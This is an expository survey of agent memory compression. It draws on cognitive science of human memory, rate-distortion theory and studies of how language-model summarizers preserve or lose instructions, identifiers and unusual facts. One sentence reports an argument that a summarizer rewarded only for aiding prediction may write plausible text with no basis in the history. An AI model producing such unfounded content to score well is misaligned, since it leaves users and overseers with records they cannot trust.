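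The most recent work, *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (Zhou, Noh and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to telling similar pictures apart. It reanalysed five datasets from a task in which people see pictures of everyday objects once and later take a surprise test. The hard part is rejecting lures, new pictures that closely resemble the old ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed that the brain does this by compressing its code, discarding what the similar pictures share. The traditional explanation is that the brain expands its code, adding dimensions to keep similar pictures apart.

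In one study, researchers passed 1,152 pairs of pictures through several neural networks and calculated how much information was lost in compressing one picture of a pair into the other. Greater loss was associated with better discrimination in 21 of 24 tests, across four datasets with a total of 675 people. Brain scans of 48 more people showed signs of compression in visual areas and the hippocampus. When the loss was calculated from networks trained to reconstruct each picture, it had almost no association with discrimination. This suggests that a code good for reproducing a picture isn't necessarily good for telling it from a similar one.

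People did worse on pictures whose compression discarded more information for each unit of distortion. A moderately compressed memory of a box of crayon chalk might lose only the chalk, while a heavily compressed one could turn the box into a crumpled bag. Long-term memories can also shrink to a gist, which raises separate questions about meaning. I'd treat the main correlation with some caution because the loss was calculated from distances between the two pictures inside a network, and more distant pictures should be easier to distinguish whether or not the brain compresses anything.

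### Can a free loss function fit anything?

A completely free loss function can fit any table of errors in which every answer occurs at least occasionally, because the formula for L turns the table into a loss function under which those errors are optimal. A good fit therefore can't show on its own that people minimize a loss, or that a compactor minimizes the loss inferred from its errors.

Restricting the loss function helps, as when Bates and colleagues cut 14,520 parameters to 20, but a restricted function can still vary widely between experiments. Van den Berg and Ma assumed that the loss from an error is its size raised to some power, and fitted this function to nine experiments on recalling colours and orientations. The average power ranged from 0.013, where nearly all errors are penalised equally, to 1.87, which is close to squared error. They had expected some variation, because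 incentives differ between experiments and motivation differs between people, but such a wide range across similar tasks makes it hard to identify a single loss function for visual working memory. Their one-parameter function also fitted slightly better than Sims's two-parameter function, after adjusting for the extra parameter.

A stronger reply is to change the cost of errors and see whether the inferred loss changes too. Sims (2018) did this with data from an older experiment in which people identified tones by loudness and earned points exchangeable for money. In one condition all errors cost the same, and in the other overestimates cost more than underestimates. The inferred loss was symmetric in the first condition and clearly asymmetric in the second. The test doesn't show whether hearing itself adapted, because a person could hear the tones as before and hedge by choosing a lower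 number.

Two further tests don't depend on payoffs. In an experiment where people identified consonants through six levels of background noise, Sims assumed that noise reduced the information rate but did not change the cost function. This let him closely predict how steeply generalization would decline at each level without adjusting any further parameters. He also treated the JPEG algorithm as a participant, counting how often it replaced one pixel value with another. JPEG's cost function is known from its design, and replacements became exponentially less frequent as their cost rose. This is a good check on the mathematics, and it also means that an exponential decline isn't evidence of anything peculiar to human perception.

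### Why should capacity be fixed?

The channel model takes C as given. It doesn't explain why the brain has that capacity, or why it doesn't devote more neurons to eight items than to one, much as a heart beats faster during exercise. Van den Berg and Ma drop the fixed limit. In their theory the brain weighs the cost of errors against the cost of neural activity, and for tasks that test one item at a time it minimizes

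Σ pᵢ c(Jᵢ) + λ Σ Jᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the precision with which memory stores item i, pᵢ is the probability that the item will be tested, c is the expected loss from an error at that precision, and λ is the penalty per unit of precision. Higher precision uses more energy because it requires more spikes. The expression has the same form as D + βR, with neural activity in place of bits.

In a simplified version where c(J) is 1/J, the best precision for item i is √(pᵢ/λ). With n equally likely items, pᵢ is 1/n, so four times as many items halve the precision of each, whereas a fixed budget of precision would cut it to a quarter. Adding items lowers precision here only because each one becomes less likely to be tested.

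In six experiments where every item was equally likely to be tested, the theory fitted better than a fixed budget. The estimated total investment also rose and then fell as items were added, peaking at about 3.5 items, whereas a fixed budget would keep it constant. In three experiments with unequal probabilities, the theory did no better than a model that divides a fixed total optimally, so those fits couldn't show whether the total is flexible.

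Van den Berg and Ma acknowledge that a finite brain must have some upper limit on memory. Their theory also leaves λ, which sets the penalty on precision, to be fitted to data, so it explains why memory should get worse with more items but not why the penalty is as large as it is. The difference between the two theories matters less for the loss function than it might seem, because both need a penalty for errors and use it to determine how memory is allocated.

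### The task the participant is really doing

Bates and colleagues point out that a participant's implicit task may differ from the one the experimenter set. Their second experiment shows how easily this can happen. When a plant appeared, participants couldn't know whether they would have to sort it or compare it with another, and they had just spent 64 trials sorting. Favouring one feature was a mistake for the memory test alone, since either feature could change, but it was quite sensible given the mixture of trials.

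The colour study has a similar mismatch. The instructions asked for the closest match, but people answered as though errors that crossed from one colour name to another carried an extra penalty. Sims, Ma and colleagues suggest that such a penalty is useful outside the laboratory, for instance in telling a ripe banana from a green one. On this view, the inferred loss describes the task that people are adapted to, and the gap between it and the instructions is itself a finding. But this interpretation weakens the test of optimality, because almost any departure from the instructions could then count as good performance on some other task.

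Rewarding accuracy should bring the two tasks closer together, but the results are mixed. Van den Berg and Ma discuss two studies that gave participants positive feedback either only for errors under a strict threshold (15 degrees in one study and 22.5 in the other) or for any error under 60 degrees. Neither study found that stricter feedback made memory more precise, though another with stronger incentives did. Their theory can accommodate the null results because, over part of that range, the gain from extra precision barely offsets its cost. In a further experiment, people remembered items better when correct answers about them earned a larger reward. People also tend to do well on recall tasks when their reward doesn't depend on accuracy, which van den Berg and Ma take as a sign that the cost function comes largely from internal incentives.

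## Verbatim fidelity: keeping the record itself

Psychologists have to infer people's loss functions from their errors, but whoever builds a compactor can choose one. The most obvious choice is verbatim fidelity, meaning closeness to the original record. There are several ways to measure it, and they can rank the same two memories differently.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

Exact match is the strictest measure, since any difference from the original counts as failure. Edit distance is the number of word (or character) insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Word overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common, and a popular variant, ROUGE-L, counts only shared words that come in the same order. Another measure is the probability that a language model assigns to the original text after reading the memory.

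Suppose the user of the accounting agent wrote "Do not email the supplier without approval", and the memory drops the word "not". The table compares the altered instruction with a fair paraphrase.

| Remembered version | Exact match | Word edits | Word overlap | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do email the supplier without approval | No | 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Get sign-off before contacting the vendor | No | 7 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

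Exact match counts both versions as failures, as it would a version missing only a comma. On the other three measures, the reversed instruction scores far better than the paraphrase.

The example is typical. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) compared instructions with reversed and reworded versions. Natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, since reversing an instruction takes only a word or two. Full rewrites with the same meaning replaced nearly every word and had an overlap of about 0.06.

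Many systems compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Similar texts should get similar lists, with a similarity of 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one of Frias's sentences left the similarity at 0.96. A check in a working system was meant to flag any rewrite that scored below 0.60, but it passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, along with all 15 faithful ones. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence left the similarity at 0.98, whereas adding two harmless words lowered it to 0.96.

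Better embeddings help. Frias also compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the original. With the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups, a random paraphrase outscored a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, though the test sets were small. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, made a learned metric much more sensitive to negation by training it on negated sentences. But the new metric still deducted only 0.09 for a replaced number. The older metric, BLEURT-20, deducted 0.05 for a replaced number and 0.06 for a misspelling.

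The probability measure instead scores a summary by how much it lowers a document's information content, −log p, when a language model processes the summary first. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, calculated this with GPT-2. The information content of a news excerpt about a whale's record swim was 580 alone, 482 after a good one-sentence summary, and 540 after a nonsense sentence built from the article's vocabulary. The nonsense sentence therefore lowered it about two-fifths as much as the good summary did. Across a larger set of summaries, longer ones and those that copied more of the source tended to score higher.

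Under this measure, the distortion from an omission depends on how predictable the missing text is. If a model given the shortened instruction assigns "not" a probability of 1/16, dropping the word adds 4 bits of distortion. Losing an invoice number made of five random digits and a letter adds about 21 bits. Of the 80 identical error lines in the agent's log, those after the first add very little if the earlier lines are in the model's context, because the model can predict each line from the one before. Counting bits could therefore rank the invoice number above most of the log, which was the most important item in the history when counting wrong tokens.

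The choice of measure can also change which compressor scores higher. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, deleted parts of BBC news articles and had a language model rebuild them. With half the characters kept, a method tuned to preserve a learned similarity score reached 0.75 on ROUGE-L, against 0.66 for a simpler method based on word frequency. But it preserved 65% of the named entities, while the simpler method preserved 72%. In one rebuilt article, "general election" became "general Kennedy".

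### Mutual information as a task-neutral score

If the probability measure uses the true probability p(x|z) of the history x given the memory z, the distortion is −log₂ p(x|z). Its average is the uncertainty about the history that remains once the memory is known. The mutual information between the history and the memory is the history's entropy, H(X), minus that average. Since H(X) is fixed, minimizing the average distortion maximizes the mutual information. A real language model only approximates the true probabilities, so on average its scores overstate the remaining uncertainty.

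Mutual information is attractive because nobody has to specify what the memory is for. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) considers any question that sorts texts into categories, such as whether a review is positive. It proves that the error rate when answering from the summary instead of the source lies between two limits, neither of which rises as mutual information increases. In its experiments, mutual information predicted performance on five later tasks better than ROUGE-L did, but BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, did better still on four of the five.

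Those limits can differ widely. A summary that contains only the invoice number carries about 21 bits of information about the history, while one that records only whether the agent may email the supplier carries at most one bit. The first has far more mutual information with the history but is useless to an agent deciding whether to send an email. Darrin and colleagues also warn that a summary can score highly and be unintelligible to people, much as the decoder swapped heads and tails without losing information.

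### The Stanford study of compressors and predictors

He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, applied mutual information to systems in which one model reads a long text and a second, usually larger, model works from its summary. They call the first model the compressor and the second the predictor. For the question-answering datasets, they estimated the mutual information as follows:

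1. They took 20 documents, each with a question, and had the compressor write 20 summaries of each.
2. They calculated the log probability of each summary given its own document and question.
3. They averaged the probability of the same summary over all 20 documents, took the logarithm, and subtracted it from the first figure.
4. They averaged the differences over all the summaries.

The estimate is high when summaries are much more probable given their own document than given the others. It can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Because the smallest compressors sometimes gave nonsense a high probability, He and colleagues used a larger model from another family to calculate the probabilities. Changing that model moved all the estimates up or down together but didn't change the trends.

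The study covered five datasets. The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictor's answers on patient records, financial reports and research papers. For stored conversations and web pages, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability.

Larger compressors preserved more information and led to better answers. On the patient records, increasing the compressor from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. The larger compressor's summaries were also up to 4.6 times shorter.

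On the web pages, the correlation between mutual information and perplexity was −0.84, so mutual information accounted for 71% of the variation in perplexity. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. He and colleagues plotted the error rate against R, the bits of mutual information per summary token, and fitted curves of the form Ce^(−bR) + D₀, modelled on the Gaussian formula. Each curve has three adjustable constants, and the Llama family had only three sizes of compressor, so a good fit doesn't prove much. Larger models are also better at most things, which could raise both mutual information and accuracy without one causing the other.

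The ceiling of 4.3 bits is also a problem because that is just enough information to pick one document out of 20. In one of the study's examples, a compressor dated a patient's heart disease to October 1995, but the date in the records was 1989. The summary would probably still have scored close to the maximum, because it gave the patient's name and plenty of other detail. Incorrect answers of this kind made up 36% of the compressor errors, and the rest were missing answers or missing details.

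In most of these experiments, the compressor also received the question before it wrote the summary, which is usually impossible for a compactor. For the conversations and some of the web pages, it did not receive the question, and larger compressors still gave lower perplexity.

### Why a convincing reconstruction can be less accurate

The summary with the wrong date was fluent. Information theory suggests one reason why fluent text might be wrong. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a requirement to the rate-distortion problem, that reconstructions should look like genuine originals:

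R(D,P) = min I(X;X̂) subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here δ measures the difference between the distributions of originals and reconstructions. At P = 0 the two distributions are identical, which Blau and Michaeli call perfect perceptual quality. A decoder can achieve this by ignoring its memory and producing random realistic examples, but its distortion is then very high.

If a coin lands heads one time in ten, a decoder with no memory of the flips makes the fewest errors by always guessing tails. It is then wrong 10% of the time, but an unbroken run of tails doesn't look like real flips of this coin. If the decoder instead guesses heads at random one time in ten, its output looks like real flips, but it is wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

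Blau and Michaeli proved that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism raises the rate-distortion curve over at least part of its range. In their examples, the increase was largest at low rates. For squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the minimum distortion at a given rate. In *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, Chen and Khisti (2026) describe a case where it exactly doubles, in which the whole sequence must look genuine and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. The best decoder then picks at random from the originals that are consistent with the memory. The true original is another such draw, and the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance.

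A realism constraint can also change what the memory keeps. Chen and Khisti note that for several Gaussian features, when the constraint is active, every feature gets some bits, including those that reverse water-filling would drop. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rate–Distortion–Perception Trade-Off in Information Theory, Generative Models, and Intelligent Communications* that zero distortion guarantees perfect realism, but a perfectly realistic reconstruction can still have high distortion.

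None of this work tests agents' summaries, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a compactor drops an invoice number for lack of space, and the model that continues the work has to refer to the invoice. The model can write "an unpaid invoice" or make up a number in the right format. The made-up number looks more like a genuine record, and training that rewards natural, complete-looking text could favour it. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem when models rebuilt text from compressed prompts. Dates and numbers often disappeared, and the models hallucinated extensively.

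The analogy is limited because the factor of two applies to squared error, which makes no sense for invoice numbers. A summary can also avoid the trade-off by saying "invoice number not kept", which is still fluent. The trade-off matters when the output has to pass for a complete record.

### When exact wording is worth the space

Identifiers are the best argument for verbatim fidelity. An invoice number, file path or web address has no gist, and one wrong character can send a payment to the wrong place. Exact match is a sensible loss function here, because a near miss is no more useful than a blank and may do more harm. Exact wording can also matter in quotations. Paraphrasing a limit set by a user or a disputed contract clause may settle an ambiguity that the agent had no authority to settle.

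Exact records also make it possible to check an agent's work. An agent that misread an error message will probably repeat the misreading in its summary, and a reader could find the mistake only by checking the original message. An archive outside the context window can hold these records.

The other attraction of a complete record is that nobody has to predict what the agent will need, since any question that can be answered from the history can be answered from the record. Any other loss function requires such a prediction, which may be wrong.

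But this neutrality only holds if everything fits. With a limited budget, something has to go, and the measure determines what. When distortion is −log₂ p(x|z), the rate-distortion function is a straight line:

R(D) = H(X) − D

Each bit of memory removes one bit of uncertainty, whatever it is about, so under this measure a bit about the user's instructions counts the same as a bit about a timestamp. If the budget is in tokens, the measure favours the text with the most bits per token, which often means random strings. A 40-character hexadecimal commit hash carries 160 bits, 40 times as much as the missing "not" in the example above, yet most such hashes in an agent's history are never needed again.

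Equal weighting therefore still favours some passages over others. Counting wrong tokens favours long passages, and counting bits favours unpredictable ones, but neither length nor unpredictability is a good guide to what the agent will use. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) derive a lower bound on summary length for any distortion measure, but describe the choice of measure as an open research question. In their experiments they used the squared distance between embeddings.

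A developer could keep the verbatim approach and give identifiers extra weight. This would work well for short strings whose exact form matters. But choosing the weights requires guessing which details later work will need, and verbatim fidelity was supposed to avoid that guess.

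## Gist fidelity: keeping the meaning

Gist fidelity weights errors using a learned model of the world, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. The model explains events by hidden causes, such as the topic of a conversation, and an error matters to the extent that it changes the causes the model infers. "The payment bounced" and "the bank rejected the transfer" share hardly any words, but replacing one with the other would add almost no distortion.

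*Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2018) proposes this as an account of human memory, called semantic compression. In this account, semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, supplies the distortion measure for episodic memory, which holds particular events. The brain stores an event as the values of the hidden variables in its model, and recalls it by generating an event that fits those values. Nagy and colleagues reject squared error as a measure because minimizing it at low rates produces pictures too blurry to recognize.

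Two events with the same hidden values are then impossible to tell apart in memory. The paper's evidence includes a hearing experiment with sound textures, such as the noise of rain. People found it harder to distinguish two recordings of the same texture when the recordings were longer, even though longer recordings differ in more ways. That makes sense if memory keeps only the texture's general statistics, which become more alike as recordings get longer.

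### The variational autoencoder

To test the idea on realistic material, Nagy and colleagues needed a model of the world that could be learned from data. They used variational autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks. The encoder turns an input x into a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. For each latent variable, the encoder gives the mean and spread of a bell curve instead of one exact value. The program draws z at random from these curves, and the decoder turns it into probabilities for the possible inputs. Training adjusts both networks to minimize

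E[−log p(x|z)] + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original input, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, and p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each variable in z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and a β-VAE allows other values.

The first term is the distortion, which is high when the decoder assigns the original a low probability. The second term contains the rate. If the encoder gives the same standard normal curve for every input, the divergence is zero and z carries no information about x. For one variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. The average divergence is an upper bound on the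 mutual information between x and z, so the expression has the form D + βR.

The first term is the same probability measure used for verbatim fidelity, where it weighted all bits equally. It can favour gist here because the decoder is simpler. In the models for chess and word lists, the decoder predicts each square or word separately once z is known. Suppose a 40-word text is equally likely to be about music or rivers, and each topic has its own 1,000 equally likely words. One bit of z that gives the topic halves the options for every word, which reduces the distortion by 40 bits. One bit about a single word reduces it by only one, so the topic goes into memory first. A model that read the words in order could infer the topic from the first word, so storing the topic would save only one bit. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their distortion measure is implicit in the structure of the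 model.

### Chess positions, word lists and sketches

Nagy and colleagues compared the errors of three such models with people's errors in published experiments. In the chess experiments, players saw a board for less than ten seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Some boards came from real games, and others had the same pieces shuffled. Amateurs placed about five pieces correctly on the real boards, while grandmasters placed nearly all the pieces correctly. The experts' advantage was much smaller on the shuffled boards.

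The chess model compressed each board, with 64 squares and 13 possible contents per square, into 64 latent variables. To imitate four levels of skill, the researchers trained it on 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 90% of about 250,000 positions from online games, along with 10,000 random boards. More training made the model steadily better at real positions but helped much less with shuffled ones. The same reasoning suggests that a crowded board from early in a game may be easier to remember than a sparse one from the end, because it is only a few moves from the starting position. The pattern of results is better evidence than the exact scores, because the researchers chose β so that the best model got about 90% of squares right, and the training sizes were only rough stand-ins for human experience.

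The word-list study used the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, a standard method for producing false memories. People study words such as "jazz", "horn", "concert" and "orchestra", all associated with "music". They recall "music", called the lure, about as often as the words they studied, even though it is not on the list. The researchers trained a model with 100 latent variables on 40-word excerpts from Wikipedia, ignoring word order, and gave it ten of the original lists. The model recalled these lists better than lists of random words, but it also recalled the lures about as often as the studied words. The researchers had adjusted β to produce these similar rates, so the similarity is not independent evidence.

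The third study concerned labels. In a 1932 experiment, people saw ambiguous drawings, including one that could be either a pair of eyeglasses or a dumbbell. When they later redrew it, they made it look more like whichever object they had heard named beforehand. For each object in five ambiguous pairs, Nagy and colleagues trained a separate model on 75,000 sketches, then gave both models in a pair the same drawing. The reconstructions gained or lost parts and changed proportions to suit the label. For example, the relative length of the line joining the two circles changed, as it does in people's drawings. This is weaker evidence than the chess study, because a model trained only on dumbbells was bound to make the drawing more like a dumbbell.

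### Forgetting as heavier compression

Most information becomes less useful as it gets older, so an efficient memory should use fewer bits to store it over time. Nagy and colleagues simulated this by increasing β. The prediction is that memory loses exact details first and the gist later.

Human recall of word lists follows this order. In one experiment, which tested people immediately, after one week or after three weeks, recall of studied words fell sharply, while recall of lures hardly changed. In another, recall of lures also approached zero after two months. In the Wikipedia model, recall of studied words fell steadily as β increased, while recall of lures first rose and then fell. At very high β, the model lost even the theme of the list. These changes are a better test of the model than the equal rates at the start, because the calibration fixed only the starting point. The sketch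 models also produced more label-related distortions at higher β, as people do after longer delays.

The theory doesn't specify how many weeks correspond to a given increase in β. The researchers also trained a new model for each value of β, and each model compressed the original again. But people have to compress what they still remember, which may lack something the more compact version needs.

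### How rare images disappear

In *The geometry of efficient codes* (2025), D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo examined what compression does to latent variables. They trained β-VAEs on small images containing two vertical corridors, one above the other, each in one of 13 positions. Identifying one of the 169 combinations takes about 7.4 bits. With a capacity of 10 nats (14 bits), the model recorded each corridor's position in a separate latent variable. With 0.3 nats (0.4 bits), similar images merged into four prototypes: both corridors on the left, both on the right, and the two mixed cases.

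The researchers then made images with the lower corridor on the left ten times as common as images with it on the right. At the lowest capacity, the model preserved the lower corridor's position only when it was on the left, and it reconstructed images with the corridor on the right as images with it on the left. D'Amato and colleagues suggest that the model can get rare images wrong because the average loss stays small anyway. Someone who saw only the reconstruction could not tell that the original was unusual.

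Adding a classification task changed the result again. When the model also had to say whether the upper corridor was to the left of the lower one, the low-capacity version kept the answer and almost nothing else. As in the experiments on human working memory, what counts as a relevant feature depended on the task. (The information bottleneck, a related method, drops reconstruction altogether and keeps only what predicts a chosen quantity.)

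### Surprise and the coffee pot

Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025), two of whom helped develop semantic compression, raise a serious objection to it in *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*. They point out that rate-distortion theory assumes that the model of the world is known and fixed. If the model is correct, a surprising event must be noise or coincidence and is unlikely to happen again. A memory with limited space should therefore forget surprising events first, but people tend to remember them in unusual detail.

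The brain also has to learn its model from the same experiences that it uses the model to compress, so compressing with a wrong model can discard the evidence needed to correct it. Nagy, Orbán and Wu imagine someone learning to make coffee in an unfamiliar stovetop pot. After several attempts, the learner concludes that the type and quantity of beans matter, while the weather, the background music and the initial temperature of the water don't. The coffee is good until one day it tastes terrible, because the water was too cold at the start and the grounds burned while it heated. Comparing this cup with earlier ones would reveal the cause, but the learner no longer remembers how warm the water was, because it had seemed irrelevant.

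Keeping the evidence for every possible model is impractical. With four variables there are already 543 possible causal structures, and with five there are about 29,000.

Nagy, Orbán and Wu propose that the brain compresses expected events heavily and stores surprising ones nearly raw, so that a better model can reinterpret them later. When the objective is D + βR, giving an event more bits is equivalent to multiplying its penalties by a larger weight. Their proposal therefore amounts to changing the distortion measure to put extra weight on events that the current model explains badly.

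Nagy, Orbán and Wu support this with a simulation in which artificial learners had to work out how many categories their examples came from. A learner that kept only its current best model often settled on too few. Keeping a small store of raw examples as well helped a great deal, and it helped more when the learner chose them by Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. Random noise can be improbable without changing beliefs, so this measure gives it less priority. The simulation stored perfect copies, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested whether storing events at varying levels of detail would work as well.

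The remedy also solves only part of the coffee problem. The bad cup is surprising, so the learner would remember it in detail, including the cold water. But the water temperatures of the earlier good cups would still be lost, because those cups were unsurprising. The learner would have to make another good cup with warm water before it could compare the two cups.

### What language models do with the odd detail

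A language model that summarizes an agent's history also relies on a model of the world learned in training. If semantic compression describes this process well, the summary should keep the gist of routine events but may drop unusual details or replace them with more typical ones. Suppose three of the accounting agent's bank transfers fail in one week. The summary might record the suppliers and amounts but not the time of each attempt. If the agent later suspects that the bank rejects transfers made after four o'clock, it can't use the summary to check.

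This is an inference, and part of it is doubtful. People write about exceptions more readily than about routine, so a model trained on their writing may well treat a dramatic event as worth keeping. The details most at risk are probably those that look like noise at the time, as the water temperature did.

Experiments have tested some of the steps. *When Less is More* (2026) studied compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters, which turn a text into a short series of vectors. A second model rebuilds the text from the vectors. Some of the texts contradicted common knowledge, such as by saying that Einstein was born in France. The researchers checked whether the altered fact survived and also asked about precise relations, such as who hit whom. The table gives results for 16-fold compression.

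| Compressor | Overlap with original wording | Accuracy on altered facts | Accuracy on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 90 billion | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The largest compressors reproduced the wording about as well as the smaller ones, or better, but they more often replaced an unusual fact with a familiar one, such as changing a white strawberry to a red one. They were trained to reconstruct the text exactly, so these errors can't come from a loss function that prefers gist. They seem to come from the prior instead, which can produce gist-like errors even when the loss function rewards exact wording.

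Larger compressors did better in the Stanford study, which used written summaries and ordinary documents. *When Less is More* used vectors and many texts chosen to conflict with what models learned in training. A larger model's extra knowledge probably helps when the text matches it and hurts when it doesn't.

Written summaries can lose qualifications too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 language model summaries with the original abstracts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Semantic compression would predict this kind of loss, because a restriction on a finding is a small detail that makes the finding less like a general rule.

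A summary can also lose facts without replacing them. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compacted 2,000 facts about pharmacology into about 3,000 characters. Asked about 20 of them, it answered eight correctly and said that the other twelve were gone. A true error rate of 10% would still produce no wrong answers in 20 questions about one time in eight. The summary had only about 1.5 characters per fact, so many of the correct answers must have come from patterns in the facts or from what Claude already knew about pharmacology, which means that the facts that survive this way are the predictable ones. Training could make invented facts more likely, though. *MaxIM* (2026) argues that a summarizer rewarded only for helping to predict a target may write plausible text with no basis in the history.

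Tests with the false-memory word lists suggest that false recognition depends more on compression than on the use of a language model. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, left twelve complete lists in the context of six models and asked which words had appeared. The three larger models wrongly accepted at most about 1% of lures, compared with 70% for people, although one smaller model accepted 20%. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) stored the lists as embeddings and recognized words by similarity. With a threshold strict enough to reject every unrelated word, this method accepted 58% of lures, close to the rate of about 55% that the paper cites for false recall in people.

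None of these experiments compares routine and surprising details in summaries of an agent's own work, so the central prediction for compactors remains untested. Developers have begun to try versions of the remedy anyway. *Worth Remembering* (2026) describes a robot that uses Bayesian surprise to decide when to store detailed visual memories. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), language-model agents solving a series of puzzles could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records of past episodes. They kept the raw episodes by default and did better than agents forced to consolidate them. An agent that keeps everything doesn't have to recognize a surprise in advance, but according to the paper, raw histories grow without limit, so an agent that runs long enough will still have to compress them.

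## Decision loss: keeping what changes the choice

An event can be typical or surprising without being important to the task. *MemoWM* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, points out that a fact that has hardly changed can be decisive, while an unpredictable change to an interface may be irrelevant. Gist fidelity doesn't separate these cases because it weights details by what they reveal about the causes of events. The information bottleneck and decision loss instead weight details by their relevance to the task. The information bottleneck keeps whatever helps predict a chosen target, and decision loss keeps whatever helps choose a good action.

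### Predicting a chosen target

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected to having to specify a distortion measure at all. Nobody knows exactly which features of a speech signal listeners use, for example, so any measure for speech amounts to "arbitrary feature selection". They proposed choosing a second variable Y, such as the transcript of the recording, and keeping the information that the original contains about Y. If X is the history and Z is the memory, the method minimizes

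[I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)] + β·I(X;Z)

The bracket is the information about Y that the memory loses, and I(X;Z) is the rate. (Tishby and colleagues put the weight on the information about Y, which is equivalent.)

The lost information equals the average KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)), the divergence between predictions of Y made from the full history and those made from the memory. The expression therefore has the form D + βR, with this divergence as the distortion measure. The review *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that later work connected the method to compression under logarithmic loss. Logarithmic loss is the −log p penalty used for verbatim fidelity, applied here to Y instead of the whole history.

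The statistics of X and Y determine the divergence, but someone still has to choose Y. For a recording, Y could reasonably be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice preserves different parts of the sound.

An obvious target for compressing an agent's memory is to preserve the agent's future behaviour. *FOCUS* (Dixit, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) describes a compressor from Microsoft that approximates this. It divides the history into steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. Ideally it would remove one step at a time and measure how much the probabilities of future behaviour changed, but that takes too much computation. Instead, a small model drafts several plans for the rest of the task and cites the earlier steps that each plan depends on. FOCUS keeps the steps that enough plans cite, along with uncited steps whose loss might lead the agent to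 repeat mistakes. Compared with using the uncompressed history, it cut peak context by up to 48% and raised success rates by up to 8.9 percentage points.

### Equal information, unequal stakes

A divergence measures how much the agent's behaviour changes but not how much worse the outcome is. Suppose the accounting agent, given the full history, always pays a certain bill by bank transfer. If one step is missing from that history, it pays by card half the time, which is just as good. The divergence is one bit and the cost is zero. If a different step is missing instead, the agent has a 1% chance of sending €10,000 to the wrong supplier. The divergence is then only 0.0145 bits, but the expected cost is €100.

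The same problem arises when two facts carry the same amount of information. Suppose the memory has room for only one of two facts: whether the user wants reports as spreadsheets or text files, and which of two bank accounts the supplier now uses. If both answers to each question are equally likely, each fact provides one bit about the correct actions, and the information bottleneck scores them equally. If the wrong format costs €1 and the wrong account costs €1,000, forgetting the format costs 50 cents on average and forgetting the account costs €500.

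Less information can even be more valuable than more information. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three linked projects. The first is finished with probability ½, and the second has a valid audit receipt with probability ½. The third is a joint release, which can go ahead only if the first project is finished and the second has a valid receipt. The agent has to predict the status of all three. An error about the release adds ½ to the loss, and an error about either of the others adds ¼.

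| What the memory holds | Information about the correct plan | Expected loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 3/8 | 0 |
| Whether the first project is finished | 1 bit | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Whether the joint release can go ahead | 0.81 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Both underlying facts | 2 bits | 0 | 3/8 |

Lin and colleagues calculate the loss for every row except the joint release, whose loss follows from the same weights. Knowing whether the release can go ahead is worth twice as much as knowing whether the first project is finished, although it provides less information about the correct plan.

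Choosing a more suitable divergence may not fix this. In *On the Rate-Distortion Theory for Task-Specific Semantic Communication*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate minimum rates for several divergences and match them to tasks, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence for classification. They leave out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because they don't think divergences can express it adequately. An agent's work is closer to reinforcement learning than to classification, since some of its errors do more harm than others.

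### Measuring distortion in lost value

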